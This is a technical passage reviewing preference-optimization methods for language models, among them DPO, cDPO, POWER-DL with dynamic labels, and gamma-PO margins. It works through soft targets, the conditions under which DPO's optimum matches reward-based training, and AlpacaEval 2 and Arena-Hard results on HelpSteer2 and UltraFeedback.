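A single win (q = 1) from a starting margin of zero gives a final margin of 0.05 when rho is 0.1, 0.40 when rho is 1 and 3.36 when rho is 100. The final margin also minimizes the soft-target loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from the starting margin, and this penalty matters most where data are scarce. A dynamic label can therefore leave a confident initial model unchanged, unlike a fixed soft target.

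A pair is "untrustworthy" here if it has few comparisons, whether or not people disagree about it, so a pair with a thousand votes split 60–40 counts as trustworthy. In language data, nearly every pair occurs once, so the number of comparisons barely differs between pairs. Any distinction has to come from shared parameters, through which training on similar comparisons changes the margin of a typical pair but not of an unusual one.

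The full method, POWER-DL, combines these labels with POWER, a loss that uses no reference model, divides log-probabilities by length and adds a likelihood term for the preferred response. The tests used Llama-3-8B on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). "Existing" means the pairs used the dataset's own responses. "Sampled" means the initial model generated new responses and ArmoRM selected the best and worst. Each cell gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score, then the Arena-Hard score.

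| Data | DPO | cDPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing | 18.5 / 10.0 | 19.1 / 8.5 | 29.6 / 19.0 | 31.5 / 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, sampled | 40.9 / 29.6 | 42.3 / 34.4 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, existing | 22.5 / 13.3 | 21.1 / 11.4 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 27.0 / 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, sampled | 44.2 / 38.4 | 45.0 / 39.5 | 46.9 / 38.0 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

Most of POWER-DL's 13-point gain over DPO comes from POWER. Dynamic labels add between 1.3 and 3.6 points in all eight comparisons. The individual differences are close to the noise, but their consistency suggests a real effect. POWER-DL also had one more setting to tune, gamma, which is fixed at zero in POWER. Fixed smoothing (cDPO) had no consistent effect.

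### Target margins that adapt to the pair

In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the model's confidence to set a gap inside the sigmoid. Their method, gamma-PO, gives pairs a larger gap when the model already separates them well and a smaller one when it does not. Adding it to SimPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores of all four models tested by 1.1 to 5.7 points and their Arena-Hard scores by 2.2 to 6.7 points.

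Gamma-PO's formula implies positive label smoothing for clear pairs and negative smoothing for ambiguous ones, because a larger gap raises the loss on a correctly ranked pair, as smoothing does. The paper describes the reverse, a label smoothing that adapts to each pair and gives ambiguous pairs softer labels. Gamma-PO also matches label smoothing only in the value of the loss, not in its gradient. Like other losses with a gap, it has no finite optimum, and it works more like a weight that favours clear pairs.

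The same experiments also test fixed smoothing, because the baseline that the paper calls rDPO has the cDPO formula. If the code matches the formula, cDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. On Arena-Hard, it beat DPO for two models and did worse for the other two.

### When DPO matches reward-based training

DPO is supposed to reach the same policy as reinforcement learning on a reward model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that this holds only if the best policy under the reinforcement learning objective makes every preferred response more likely than its rival. Write G for log policy(A) − log policy(B), the policy's raw gap, and G_ref for the same quantity in the reference model. The best policy has

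G = G_ref + (reward gap) / beta

If the reference model strongly favours B, G can stay negative. With G_ref = −30, a target of 0.8 and beta = 0.1, the best policy has G = −16.1 and is still about ten million times as likely to write B as A. DPO with a hard label pushes G up without limit, so the paper concludes that the two methods optimise different objectives in such cases.

Soft targets remove the conflict because the soft-target loss is lowest where beta × (G − G_ref) equals log(t / (1 − t)), which is the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. Substituting the reward gap gives the formula above, whatever the sign of G. Hard labels drawn with the true probabilities give the same optimum on average. Minimizing the loss on a single hard label sends G to infinity even when the paper's condition holds, while the reinforcement learning optimum stays finite. Whether DPO's optimum matches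 the best policy therefore depends on the labels, not on the paper's condition, which determines whether that policy ranks A above B.

Pan and colleagues raise a separate concern without assuming Bradley-Terry. If winners and losers are independent draws, the DPO optimum multiplies the reference probability of each response by (frequency as winner / frequency as loser)^(1/beta) and normalises the result. A mediocre response that is only compared with bad ones would get a large boost in probability. Accurate soft targets avoid this when Bradley-Terry holds, because they fix the reward difference for each pair regardless of how often the pair appears.

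*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports that 45.5% of UltraFeedback pairs violated the condition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at beta = 0.1, which indicates how often the ranking problem could arise. The reference gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the average reward gap divided by beta was only 0.20. The 0.20 looks too small, because it implies an average reward gap of 0.02, or a preference probability of 50.5%, between the best and worst responses. The rewards probably come from ArmoRM, whose scores are not log-odds. If every pair had a target of 0.8, the correction would be 13.9 nats, and with normally distributed gaps the violation rate would be about 34%.

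Even that figure overstates the problem, because raw gaps depend heavily on length. A longer response nearly always has a lower probability, so a detailed winner can violate the condition however good it is. Forcing G above zero on every pair would therefore favour short answers.

A poor reference model is still a problem. The researchers made one by fine-tuning Llama on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the rest with hard labels. DPO scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, while their method with an added gap scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The researchers attribute DPO's lower scores to its fading gradient. At beta = 0.1, if the reference gap is −50 and the policy has closed it to 0, the margin is 5 and the hard-label multiplier is only 0.007.

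With a soft target of 0.8, training would stop after 13.9 of those 50 nats. That is the right stopping point if beta matches how much the reference model should be trusted. If it doesn't, a lower beta or a better reference model corrects the problem without changing the targets' estimates of people's preferences.
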